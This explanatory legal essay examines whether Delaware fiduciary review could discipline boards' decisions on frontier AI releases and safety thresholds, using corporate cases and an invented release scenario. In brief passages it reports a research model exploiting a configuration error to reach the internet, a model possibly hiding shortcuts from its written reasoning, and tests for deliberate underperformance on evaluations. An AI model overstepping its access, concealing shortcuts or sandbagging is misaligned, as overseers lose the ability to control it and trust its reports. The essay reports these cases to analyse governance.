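# Delaware fiduciary review and frontier AI safety: could courts discipline board decisions on model release and capability thresholds?

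## How Delaware courts review what boards decide

Delaware fiduciary review is how courts in the US state of Delaware judge whether a corporation's directors and officers have met their duties to it. Directors sit on the board and hold final authority over the company, and officers, such as the chief executive, manage it from day to day. Stockholders bring nearly all the cases, typically after a merger, a takeover fight, a lavish pay award or a corporate disaster.

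Delaware fiduciary review bears on AI safety because most of the large US frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, are Delaware corporations. Their boards and executives decide whether to release a model to staff, selected customers or the public. Many of these developers have also published safety frameworks, which are rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and responding to the results. A framework usually contains capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer says it will add safeguards or hold a model back. The question is whether a board that released a model carelessly, or ignored its own threshold, would have reason to fear a Delaware court, and whether that fear would improve its later decisions.

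### Why Delaware law governs

The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* counts 2.28 million business entities in the state, more than twice its population of about a million. They include over two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Most of the entities are limited liability companies with no public profile, and 425,765 are corporations.

One of them is Anthropic, which is a Delaware public benefit corporation according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public. Directors of this kind of for-profit corporation must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the corporation affects. OpenAI moved its business into a Delaware public benefit corporation under a nonprofit parent in 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Delaware's attorney general had by then spent more than a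 year reviewing the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta are ordinary Delaware corporations. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is an exception. It merged in February 2026 with the rocket maker SpaceX, whose *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) lists Texas as the company's legal home.

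Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes among a corporation, its directors, its officers and its stockholders. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco, but Delaware law determines what its directors owe, even if a stockholder sues in California. In a case pending in a California federal court, a stockholder has accused Alphabet's directors of ignoring warnings that the company was unlawfully training AI models on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. The judge there would still look to Delaware law for the directors' duties. The doctrine covers only a company's internal relations, so a person injured by a model, or a state that wants to regulate releases, relies on other law.

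Many of the disputes go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist court that sits without a jury. One judge, the chancellor or a vice chancellor, hears the witnesses, finds the facts and explains the result in a written opinion, often a very long one. Appeals go straight to the Delaware Supreme Court. The state's Division of Corporations credits Chancery with most of the modern American case law on corporations. The Division has an interest in promoting Delaware, but few corporate lawyers would disagree. Directors who never go to court can learn from the opinions what conduct the court approves of, so any discipline Delaware exerts on boards comes partly through this guidance and not only through judgments against them.

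### What directors and officers owe

The duty of care requires directors to decide on adequate information. In Delaware, they breach it only through gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, not for themselves or someone else. A director who knowingly disregards a duty acts in bad faith, which Delaware treats as disloyalty even when the director gains nothing. Officers owe the same duties. The distinction between care and loyalty matters because a company's charter can free its directors from paying damages for carelessness but never for disloyalty.

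Vice Chancellor Travis Laster wrote in *In re Trados* (2013) that these duties require directors to try, in good faith and on an informed basis, to maximize the corporation's long-term value for the benefit of its stockholders. A board may therefore give to charity or pay higher wages than it has to if it reasons that doing so will bring greater profit later. The same reasoning covers a board that pays for extra safety tests or delays a launch. Directors also do not have to do what stockholders happen to want. Laster quoted with approval an earlier Chancery opinion's statement that "Directors are not thermometers." If most of a developer's investors wanted a faster release, the board could refuse in good faith.

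Directors of public benefit corporations have a broader duty, since they must weigh the public's interests as well as the stockholders'. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, calls the form uncharted territory for companies that may be worth trillions of dollars.

### Standards of conduct and standards of review

All of this describes a standard of conduct, which is how directors should behave. When a stockholder sues, the court applies a standard of review to decide whether to intervene. The two standards differ by design. In every situation, Laster wrote in *Trados*, the standard of review is more forgiving of directors than the standard of conduct. A board that skims a safety evaluation before approving a model may well fall short of what the duty of care expects and still win in court. Readers of confident statements that directors "have a fiduciary duty"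 to manage AI risk can easily forget that a Delaware judge might not intervene even when a board fails to act as it should.

Delaware has three levels of review. The table follows the account in *Trados*.

| Standard of review | What triggers it | Who bears the burden | What the court asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business judgment rule | Nothing special: it is the default where most of the deciding directors were disinterested and independent | The stockholder, who must rebut a presumption in the directors' favor | Did the directors act on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest? If so, was the decision at least rational? |
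| Enhanced scrutiny | Particular recurring situations that can sway even independent directors, chiefly resisting a hostile takeover (*Unocal*) and selling the company (*Revlon*) | The directors | Were their motives proper, and did they act reasonably? |
| Entire fairness | An actual conflict of interest that leaves the board without a disinterested and independent majority | The directors, once the stockholder has proved the conflict | Was the transaction the product of fair dealing and a fair price? |

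*Trados* shows that the level of review matters but does not decide a case by itself. The company sold itself in 2005 for $60 million. Managers took $7.8 million of that under a bonus plan. The holders of preferred stock, mainly venture capital funds, took the remaining $52.2 million, because their shares entitled them to the first $57.9 million of any sale proceeds left for stockholders. The common stockholders got nothing, and one of them sued. Laster examined each director and found that six of the seven were not disinterested and independent, because some stood to collect bonuses and new jobs and others worked for the funds. He therefore applied entire fairness, the strictest test. The directors still won. They had given little thought to the common stockholders' interests, but Laster concluded that the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale, so zero was a fair price for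 it.

Lawyers nevertheless fight hardest over which level of review applies, since the answer often decides whether a case survives its first hearing. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), stockholders of the travel company Tripadvisor and its parent objected to a plan to turn both into Nevada corporations. They argued that the plan should be reviewed for entire fairness because the controlling stockholder, Gregory Maffei, and the directors would gain from Nevada's lighter liability. The Court of Chancery agreed and let the case go on. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed and applied the business judgment rule, reasoning that protection from future lawsuits over future conduct was too speculative a benefit to count as a conflict. The ruling makes it harder to discipline frontier developers through Delaware, because a company that finds the state's courts too demanding can usually leave without those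 courts closely examining its reasons.

The scheme has been stable in outline for decades. Hamermesh, Jacobs and Strine, two of them former Delaware judges, defend a three-level structure in *Optimizing the World's Leading Corporate Law* (2022), as Jacobs and Strine did in 2001. The law firm Wachtell Lipton's *Takeover Law and Practice* (2026) still organizes its advice to boards around the same levels. The details are less settled. The state legislature recently added "safe harbors" that shield some conflicted transactions if the company follows set approval procedures. Stein (2024), in *Judicial Review in Public and Private Governance*, argues that the standards have become unpredictable and incoherent, and cites judges in support, including Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery and said "the struggle is real" about one doctrinal tangle.

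### Process review

Delaware courts review ordinary business decisions under the business judgment rule. This is process review, in which a court does not judge whether the decision was correct but looks mainly at how the board reached it, including what information the directors had, whether they were independent, and whether they acted in good faith.

Stein points out that a court can examine three things: the facts a board relied on, the directors' motives, and the action they chose. Suppose a board approves the launch of a model after concluding that it falls below a capability threshold. The conclusion about the threshold is a claim of fact, and the launch is the action. The directors' motive might be to benefit the company or, say, to raise the price of shares they were about to sell. Judges applying the business judgment rule defer heavily to the board on the launch and, if the directors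 informed themselves, on the threshold too. Boards lose that deference most readily when there is evidence of a selfish motive.

One reason for this restraint is that Delaware's statute gives the management of every corporation to its board, not to its stockholders or a court. Stein explains that Delaware judges also defer because they are not business managers and lack the expertise to say what a board should have done. They are wary of hindsight too. In a 2009 ruling that Stein cites, the Court of Chancery held that a board's business decisions are not open to challenge merely because other choices look better afterwards. Hindsight would be a serious concern after an AI accident, when the warning signs in a test report may seem much clearer than they did when the board voted.

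Courts reviewing a board's process also consider the substance of its decision to some extent. Even under the business judgment rule, a court will infer bad faith from a decision with no rational basis, one "so blatantly imprudent that it is inexplicable", a phrase Laster borrowed from three fellow Delaware judges. Very few decisions are that bad. Enhanced scrutiny and entire fairness involve a closer look at the merits, because a judge has to assess the action or price itself to decide whether it was reasonable or fair.

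Courts that focus on process can still be strict. In 2026 the Court of Chancery blocked a plan by the internet company Cloudflare to preserve its two founders' voting control. A special committee of the board had considered the plan, which is ordinarily good protection. But the court found a reasonable chance that stockholders could prove the committee had acted to appease the founders rather than to advance the company's interests, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. Meta faces a hearing in the same court in January over its plan to create nonvoting shares, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*. These disputes are about who controls a company, an area where Delaware judges have long experience and the conflict of interest is plain. A safety committee that told a chief executive what he or she wanted to hear would raise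 a similar suspicion about motive, but the court has no practice in reviewing safety decisions.

### The derivative suit

If directors harm their company, the legal claim belongs to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, and directors seldom choose to sue themselves. A derivative suit lets a stockholder bring the claim on the corporation's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers. Palm and Kearney describe it in *The Basics of Directors' Duties in Delaware* (1997) as a remedy of equity, the body of law that Chancery administers. Any damages go to the corporation, not to the stockholder who sued. In *Trados*, by contrast, the common stockholders sued for themselves because the sale had wiped out their own shares. A bad release decision would hurt stockholders mainly by hurting the company, through fines, lawsuits and lost customers, so a claim over it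 would almost always be derivative. Members of the public who own no stock could not bring a derivative suit, even if the model had badly harmed them.

Delaware sets no minimum shareholding for bringing these suits, but Texas now lets its corporations require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, which can be set as high as 3% of the shares, before suing, as Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) explains. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Massive Merger Has Big Texas Ripples* (2026) gives a value of $1.25 trillion for the merged SpaceX and xAI, so a 3% stake would be worth $37.5 billion.

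### No ruling yet on AI safety

As of December 2026, no Delaware court is known to have ruled on whether a board breached its duties in a decision about AI safety. Lawyers at Akerman, writing in Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, also knew of no final Delaware decision on AI governance failures under *Caremark*, the doctrine that makes directors liable for failing in bad faith to monitor their company. The suit against Alphabet's board is about copyright and biometric data. A recent case about physical safety involved aircraft rather than AI. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that in 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a derivative suit over the safety and manufacturing problems at Boeing that culminated in a door plug blowing out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024.

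Every statement about how Delaware would treat a release decision therefore extends a rule that judges made for mergers, takeovers or product safety, and depends on whether the reasons behind that rule hold for a frontier model. The business judgment rule is the easiest to extend, because it is the default for any business decision and a product launch is plainly one. *Caremark* and enhanced scrutiny are harder to extend, and the outcome under them would depend on who at the developer made the decision, what they knew about the model at the time, and how much of that anyone wrote down.

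## Who decides on thresholds and releases, and what record they leave

Under OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes the final decision on whether to release a model. The board can overturn that decision but does not have to approve it first. This affects what a Delaware court could review. If directors vote on a release, a stockholder can challenge that vote as a business decision, but if they leave releases to management, the stockholder has to challenge how they supervised management, which is usually harder.

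### From test results to release

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. The framework is meant for severe harms, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

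Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and the test scores inform that decision but don't determine it. The group can also ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough, and then makes a recommendation to the chief executive.

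OpenAI describes some of the paperwork in a companion document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The table combines the two documents.

| Stage | Who acts | What they write down |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff run the tests | A Capabilities Report |
| Threshold | The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed it | The group's decision and reasons |
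| Safeguards | The group judges whether they are adequate and recommends what to do | A Safeguards Report and the recommendation |
| Release | The chief executive or a delegate decides, and accepts any remaining risk | A justification for accepting the risk, and a public account of the tests |
| Oversight | The board's Safety and Security Committee may review the decision, and the board may reverse it | Any reports the committee asks for, and its minutes |
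| Changes to the framework | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, and the chief executive or a delegate decides | The new version and a list of changes |

The Safety Advisory Group has little independence from the executive it advises. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members and chair, and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI acknowledges that the group cannot "filibuster". Executives normally choose their own advisers, but this lack of independence means that a court would give the group's approval less weight than the approval of independent directors.

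OpenAI has since added checks at earlier stages. A model must now pass a safety review before employees can use it outside the research environment, and another before the public can, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team that did this work, but OpenAI says the team remains, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

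Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside both management and the board whose trustees elect most of the company's directors, gained new powers over safety reporting in April 2026. Anthropic must now brief the trustees regularly. The trustees can also request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and they must approve the reviewers. But the trustees are not directors, so if a stockholder sued the board over a release, evidence that the trustees had been thoroughly briefed would not show that the directors had been.

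### When the board does not decide

The business judgment rule protects directors who make a decision, so it does not apply if the chief executive approves a launch and the directors never consider it. A stockholder who blames the directors must then usually bring a *Caremark* claim, which requires bad faith. Even gross carelessness is not enough.

A stockholder could challenge the launch as the chief executive's own decision, even if the board was not involved.

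It is not always clear whether a board has decided something or only supervised it. Suppose OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reads the reports on a launch, discusses them and lets the launch go ahead. A court could well treat that as a deliberate decision not to intervene and defer to it much as it would to a vote. If the committee never looked at the reports, it made no decision for a court to defer to. So even directors who agree with management have a reason to discuss a release and record why they let it proceed.

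### Who can change a threshold

Companies write their own published thresholds and can change them, so a board that ignored one may not be an easy target for a lawsuit.

OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, it was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

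This sequence illustrates a weakness in the arrangement. Unless the board steps in, the executive who wants to launch a model also makes the final decision on the rule that might delay it. The sequence is not evidence of bad faith, because OpenAI had given notice that it would revise its rules.

The 2025 framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A chief executive who cited only a competitor's launch date would not meet these conditions.

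Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone because, it argues, if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. These changes make a lawsuit harder, because a stockholder could not assume that a model that crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds should have stayed unreleased, and would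 have to check what the policy required on the day of the decision.

A company can reach different conclusions about whether it has crossed a threshold, depending on what it assesses. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that greatly accelerates AI research. The company will consider it met if, among other things, it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote in the safety report for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met this threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the statements can both be true, because the first is about a single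 model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. That seems right, but directors who had read only one of the documents would have missed part of the company's assessment.

### What goes on the record

Most frontier developers publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safeguards, when they launch a model. Anthropic's Risk Reports also explain whether the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on how the company reviews a model before its own staff use it, and another in which its model Claude reviews the risk assessment. It also lists reasons the assessment might be wrong, including that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. A candid list like this could help directors by showing that the company took the problem seriously, but it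 could also help a stockholder prove that the directors had been warned.

Google calls its capability thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the company's approach to safety and security for the model, which it released in October. Google tested the model for help with weapons and cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The results fill more than 90 pages of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which also covers tests by outsiders and whether the model might deliberately do badly on an evaluation. Google also reported that AI had automated some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end.

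Directors rarely have time to read reports of this length, and a summary can mislead them. Suppose a developer trains a model not to take shortcuts, and its written reasoning then mentions far fewer of them. The model may be taking fewer shortcuts, or it may still be taking them without mentioning them. A slide that showed only the drop in mentions would be accurate, but it could lead the board to believe wrongly that the training had worked.

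OpenAI writes a justification whenever it accepts a model's remaining risk, and it commits to listing the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurred and nobody acted, OpenAI could hardly argue in court that no one had known what to look for. The company also keeps a record in borderline cases. When it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence.

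OpenAI wants to go further and produce safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, describes this as a standard the company is still working towards. In November, OpenAI began letting assessors from four outside organizations work inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Management should find it harder to dismiss these assessors' findings than those of its own employees, and directors should find it harder to claim they never needed to see them.

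All of these documents mainly describe the model, but a court would mostly examine the directors' conduct. Even a 90-page safety report does not show whether any director read it. To find that out, a judge would look at board minutes, the slides management sent before meetings, and emails. Companies do not normally publish these records, so outsiders can know almost nothing about how the board used a model's test results, even when they know the results in detail.

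### Recent decisions to hold back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in its ability to hack. It gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI later found, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. People could therefore reasonably disagree about how much caution the model called for. The restriction itself does not show whether the directors voted on it, heard about it beforehand or learned of it afterwards, and a court would want to know this if a stockholder complained about the lost sales.

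OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after its monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company investigated and closed the gap before resuming, according to EconoTimes' summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. OpenAI also disclosed that it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. EconoTimes attributes these decisions to the company and does not mention the board, though the board may still have played a part. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive could have held back a release without a board vote, and the board could have ordered a different course.

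*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic held back its models without a court order. Fiduciary review would matter more at a company whose managers wanted to go ahead with a release.

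### An invented release decision

Suppose an ordinary Delaware corporation has published a capability threshold for cyberattacks. If a model succeeds in at least 50% of a set of simulated attacks on well-defended networks, the company will not release it without extra safeguards. Its newest model succeeds in 47%, with a margin of error of five percentage points, so the model's true success rate could be above the threshold.

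The head of safety asks for four more weeks to repeat the tests with better tools. A rival will launch a model in ten days, and the chief executive asks the board to approve the release now. The directors hold a 40-minute call, working from a 12-slide summary that gives the score, the margin of error and the rival's launch date. They approve the release without the extra safeguards.

This case is invented, and it has two variants:

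- **The unheard objection.** Nobody tells the board that the head of safety wanted more time. The request survives only in emails between the head of safety and the chief executive.
- **The overruled objection.** The head of safety puts the request to the directors two days before the call. They take advice from an outside expert on testing, discuss the request on the call and decide not to wait. The minutes record the objection, the advice and the directors' reasons.

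## The business judgment rule applied to a decision to release a model

The business judgment rule presumes that directors acted properly when they voted to release a model. A stockholder who challenges the vote needs specific facts about those directors and that vote to rebut the presumption.

### Rebutting the presumption

A plaintiff can rebut the business judgment rule by showing that most of the directors had a conflict of interest or depended on someone who did. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* defines a director's material interest, in its rules on dealings with insiders, as a benefit that stockholders generally do not share and that could be expected to impair the director's objectivity. Owning stock is not enough, because directors who own it gain from a successful launch along with every other stockholder. A bonus for launching before the end of the quarter could qualify,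 because stockholders generally would not receive it.

Under the same rules, courts strongly presume that a director of a listed company is disinterested if the board has found the director independent by the stock exchange's tests. It is unclear how far this presumption applies to a product launch, but it would probably make a judge more reluctant to find a conflict.

A stockholder can also allege bad faith. In its 2006 Disney decision, the Delaware Supreme Court described two kinds of bad faith, acting with an actual intent to do harm and consciously disregarding one's responsibilities (The Lipton Archive, *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Disney Case the Business Judgement Rule Prevails*, 2006). Directors seldom want their company's product to do damage, so a case about a release would depend on showing conscious disregard. An email in which a director wrote that the model had probably crossed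 the threshold, and that the board had better not ask, would be strong evidence, but such emails are rare.

Most complaints about a rushed release would therefore allege gross negligence. Before they decide, directors must inform themselves of all material information reasonably available to them. The word "reasonably" gives them some discretion. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, quote a 1989 Chancery ruling that how much information to gather is itself a business judgment, though they add that courts do review it. A board can decide that another month of tests is not worth the delay if it knows enough to make that choice.

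If the stockholder rebuts the presumption, the directors must prove that their decision was entirely fair. In a merger, a judge can compare the price with the value of the shares. A model release has no such price, so it is unclear what the directors would need to prove. They could still win, as the directors in *Trados* did.

### An uninformed decision: *Smith v. Van Gorkom*

The best-known case of a board failing to inform itself is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 1985. Trans Union, a listed company, made most of its money leasing railcars. Its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, was close to retirement. In September 1980 he offered to sell the company to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially, for $55 a share, or about $690 million. The shares were trading at about $38. Van Gorkom had arrived at $55 by working out how much a buyer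 could borrow and then repay from Trans Union's cash flow, without trying to find out what the company was worth.

Pritzker wanted an answer to his offer by the evening of Sunday, September 21. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday and told almost nobody why. An hour before it, he told his senior managers about the offer, and all of them objected except the two who already knew.

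The board met for about two hours. Van Gorkom spoke for 20 minutes, without mentioning that he had proposed the price himself. The directors had no documents on the deal, because the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study. Van Gorkom had not invited the company's investment bank. The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, had learned of the sale that morning. He told the directors that $55 was in the range of a fair price, but at the beginning of it. No director asked him why or asked to see his figures. A lawyer warned them that they might be sued if they turned the offer down. They approved it, and Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

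Four of Trans Union's five outside directors were chief executives, the fifth had been dean of the University of Chicago's business school, and all of them knew the company's business well. The trial judge ruled in the directors' favor, but a majority of the Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Horsey, writing for the majority in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, found the directors grossly negligent for approving the sale after two hours, with no notice and "without the exigency of a crisis or emergency". The majority considered only what the board knew on the Saturday it approved the sale, and found that its later attempts to improve the deal did not cure the original failure. They ordered judgment against the directors for the fair value of the stockholders' shares.

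The court faulted the directors for not learning more when it would have taken little effort. A few questions to Romans would have revealed that his study was not a valuation and that most of the senior managers opposed the sale. The court did not decide that $55 was too low. It also did not require boards to hire a bank or commission an outside valuation, since a company's own staff may know its value better.

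### Relying on staff and experts

Directors cannot run cyberattack simulations themselves, and Delaware law does not expect them to. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on an outsider if they reasonably believe the subject is within that person's expertise and if the company chose the person with reasonable care. *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (Langenbucher, 2024) notes that courts review those two conditions strictly, without the deference of the business judgment rule. If a developer let its chief executive pick a friendly tester, the board might lose this protection.

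Trans Union's directors invoked section 141(e) unsuccessfully. Van Gorkom's talk did not count as a report because he was describing an agreement he had not read. The Delaware Supreme Court wrote that a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance", and that the directors should have asked questions given the haste and the missing documents. By that test, a board could accept a success rate measured by the company's own safety staff without repeating the experiment. Its defense would be weaker if no director asked an obvious question raised by the slides.

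Section 141(e) mentions only directors and members of board committees. A chief executive who approves a release alone, as OpenAI's framework allows, could not invoke it for that decision. Its protection is also less certain for a director with a personal stake in the outcome, such as a founder. Uebler (2020), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, argues that such directors should be able to rely on experts too.

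### Exculpation

After *Van Gorkom*, and amid a crisis in directors' liability insurance, the Delaware legislature enacted section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code, which lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages to the company or its stockholders for a breach of fiduciary duty. The exceptions are disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, improper personal benefits, and unlawful dividends or share purchases. A charter can therefore protect directors from damages for gross negligence, the basis for liability in *Van Gorkom*. Most large corporations adopted this optional protection after the case, according to the casebook H2O's *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation (Del. 2006)*.

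Since August 2022, companies have been able to protect officers as well, as Archer's *Delaware Now Allows a Corporation to Protect Its Officers from Personal Liability* (2022) explains. The main difference from directors' protection is that officers' protection does not apply to claims brought by the company or on its behalf. A suit over a release would almost always be derivative, so officers' protection would rarely apply. The table assumes a charter with the broadest protection the statute allows.

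| Who, and for what | Derivative suit | Stockholders suing for their own losses |
|---|---|---|
| A director, for gross negligence | No damages | No damages |
| A senior officer, for gross negligence | Damages possible | No damages |
| Either, for disloyalty or bad faith | Damages possible | Damages possible |

Exculpatory charter provisions often end a case at the start. In a 2015 ruling about the drug company Cornerstone, the Delaware Supreme Court held that if a stockholder seeks only damages, the court will dismiss each director protected by such a provision unless the stockholder pleads a claim against that director that the provision does not cover. This rule applies whatever the standard of review, according to Justia's *In Re Cornerstone Theraputics, Inc. Leal, et al. v. Meeks, et al*. The stockholder must allege facts showing that the director had an interest in the transaction,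 lacked independence or acted in bad faith, according to Troutman's *Delaware Supreme Court Preserves Benefit of Exculpatory Provisions for Independent Directors*.

Stockholders have tried to get around exculpation by arguing that extreme carelessness amounts to bad faith. They made this argument in the Disney case, which concerned the hiring and firing of Michael Ovitz, an executive whose severance package was worth $130 million, according to Morris James' *Disney Ruling Affirmed* (2006). After a long trial, the Court of Chancery found that the directors had been at most "ordinarily negligent" in hiring Ovitz (Potter Anderson, 2006). The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that they had not breached their duties, and rejected the claim that deciding without adequate information is itself bad faith. The H2O casebook describes the case as the closest Delaware courts had come since *Van Gorkom* to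 making disinterested directors pay damages after a trial. It also raises the fair question of whether Disney's process was really so different from Trans Union's.

### The invented release

A stockholder suing over the board's vote in the invented case would plead facts like these:

- The directors spent 40 minutes and 12 slides on a decision that could expose the company to very large losses.
- The model's true success rate could have been as high as 52%, above the company's 50% threshold, and the directors had the numbers in front of them.
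- Four more weeks of testing with better tools could have reduced the uncertainty.
- The board had no emergency to deal with, only a competitor's launch date.
- In the version with the unheard objection, the chief executive kept the head of safety's request from the board.

The decision resembles *Van Gorkom* in some ways. The call was shorter than Trans Union's meeting, an outsider's timetable drove the decision, and in one version the directors never learned that a senior colleague objected. But the directors had a written summary with the central number and its margin of error, which is more than Trans Union's board had. The court also relied on a statute requiring directors to make an informed and deliberate decision before approving a merger. Delaware's corporate statute has no equivalent for product launches, which are routine.

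A claim based on the overruled objection would be weak, because the directors heard the case for waiting, took advice from an outside expert and recorded their reasons. The business judgment rule is meant to protect such directors even if a judge thinks they chose badly. The case is closer if the directors never heard the objection. They could argue that four more weeks of tests would have cost too much, but they could have learned of the objection simply by asking whether the safety staff agreed with the release. A court might call that failure gross negligence, though ordinary negligence seems more likely given the outcome for the Disney directors.

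If the charter contains the usual exculpation clause, the difference would hardly matter to the directors. Even a judge who thought them grossly negligent would have to dismiss a claim for damages, unless the stockholder could also plead disloyalty or bad faith. The facts do not support either. The directors could not have consciously disregarded an objection that never reached them, and if it did reach them, they considered it and disagreed, so the case would probably end before any director had to testify.

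The chief executive, as an officer, is more exposed in a derivative suit. A stockholder who could show gross negligence in preparing the slides, or in leaving out the head of safety's request, might recover money for the company. Deliberately misleading the board would also be disloyal. If the chief executive is also a director, the charter would protect his or her vote as a director but not the briefing given as an officer.

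Exculpation applies only to damages. A stockholder who asked the court to stop the release could still rely on the directors' gross negligence, although ten days is very little time to learn of the vote and sue.

### A decision to delay

Suppose the board gives the head of safety the four weeks. The rival launches first and wins several large customers, and a stockholder sues the directors over the lost sales. The same presumption protects them. They need only a rational reason connected to the company's long-term interest, and they could easily argue that an attack traced to the model could cost the company more than a month's revenue through lawsuits, regulation and lost trust. The court would not check whether that forecast was right. Helleringer and Möslein write that acting in a company's interest typically includes considering its sustainability and stakeholders, and that courts generally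 defer to directors who meet the rule's conditions even when the results are bad.

Courts have accepted much weaker reasons for giving up revenue. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a Chicago Cubs stockholder sued, claiming the team was losing money because its president refused to install lights for night games. The president reportedly considered baseball a daytime sport and worried about the effect on the neighborhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case and suggested that the neighborhood's condition could matter to the team's long-term interests.

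A board that delays a model must meet the same conditions for protection under the business judgment rule as one that releases it. Directors who postponed a model without reading anything about it could be grossly negligent, and a director with a large investment in a rival would have a conflict. The directors of an ordinary corporation should also record how the delay helps the company. If they recorded instead that they meant to protect the public at the stockholders' expense, they would invite a challenge that the rule might not defeat.

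An executive who tells colleagues that fiduciary duty requires a launch is nearly always wrong. Trans Union's directors received similar advice from their lawyer, who warned that they might be sued if they refused Pritzker's buyout offer. They cited that advice in their defense but lost the case.

### Whether AI raises the standard of information

Helleringer and Möslein predict an "AI judgment rule", under which directors who decide without using available AI tools may lose the protection of the business judgment rule. They argue that because directors must be reasonably informed and AI can analyze far more data than people can, boards will find it harder to justify ignoring these tools as they become cheaper and more accurate. They also speculate that courts might expect directors to use AI to correct their own biases, such as looking for evidence that confirms what they already believe.

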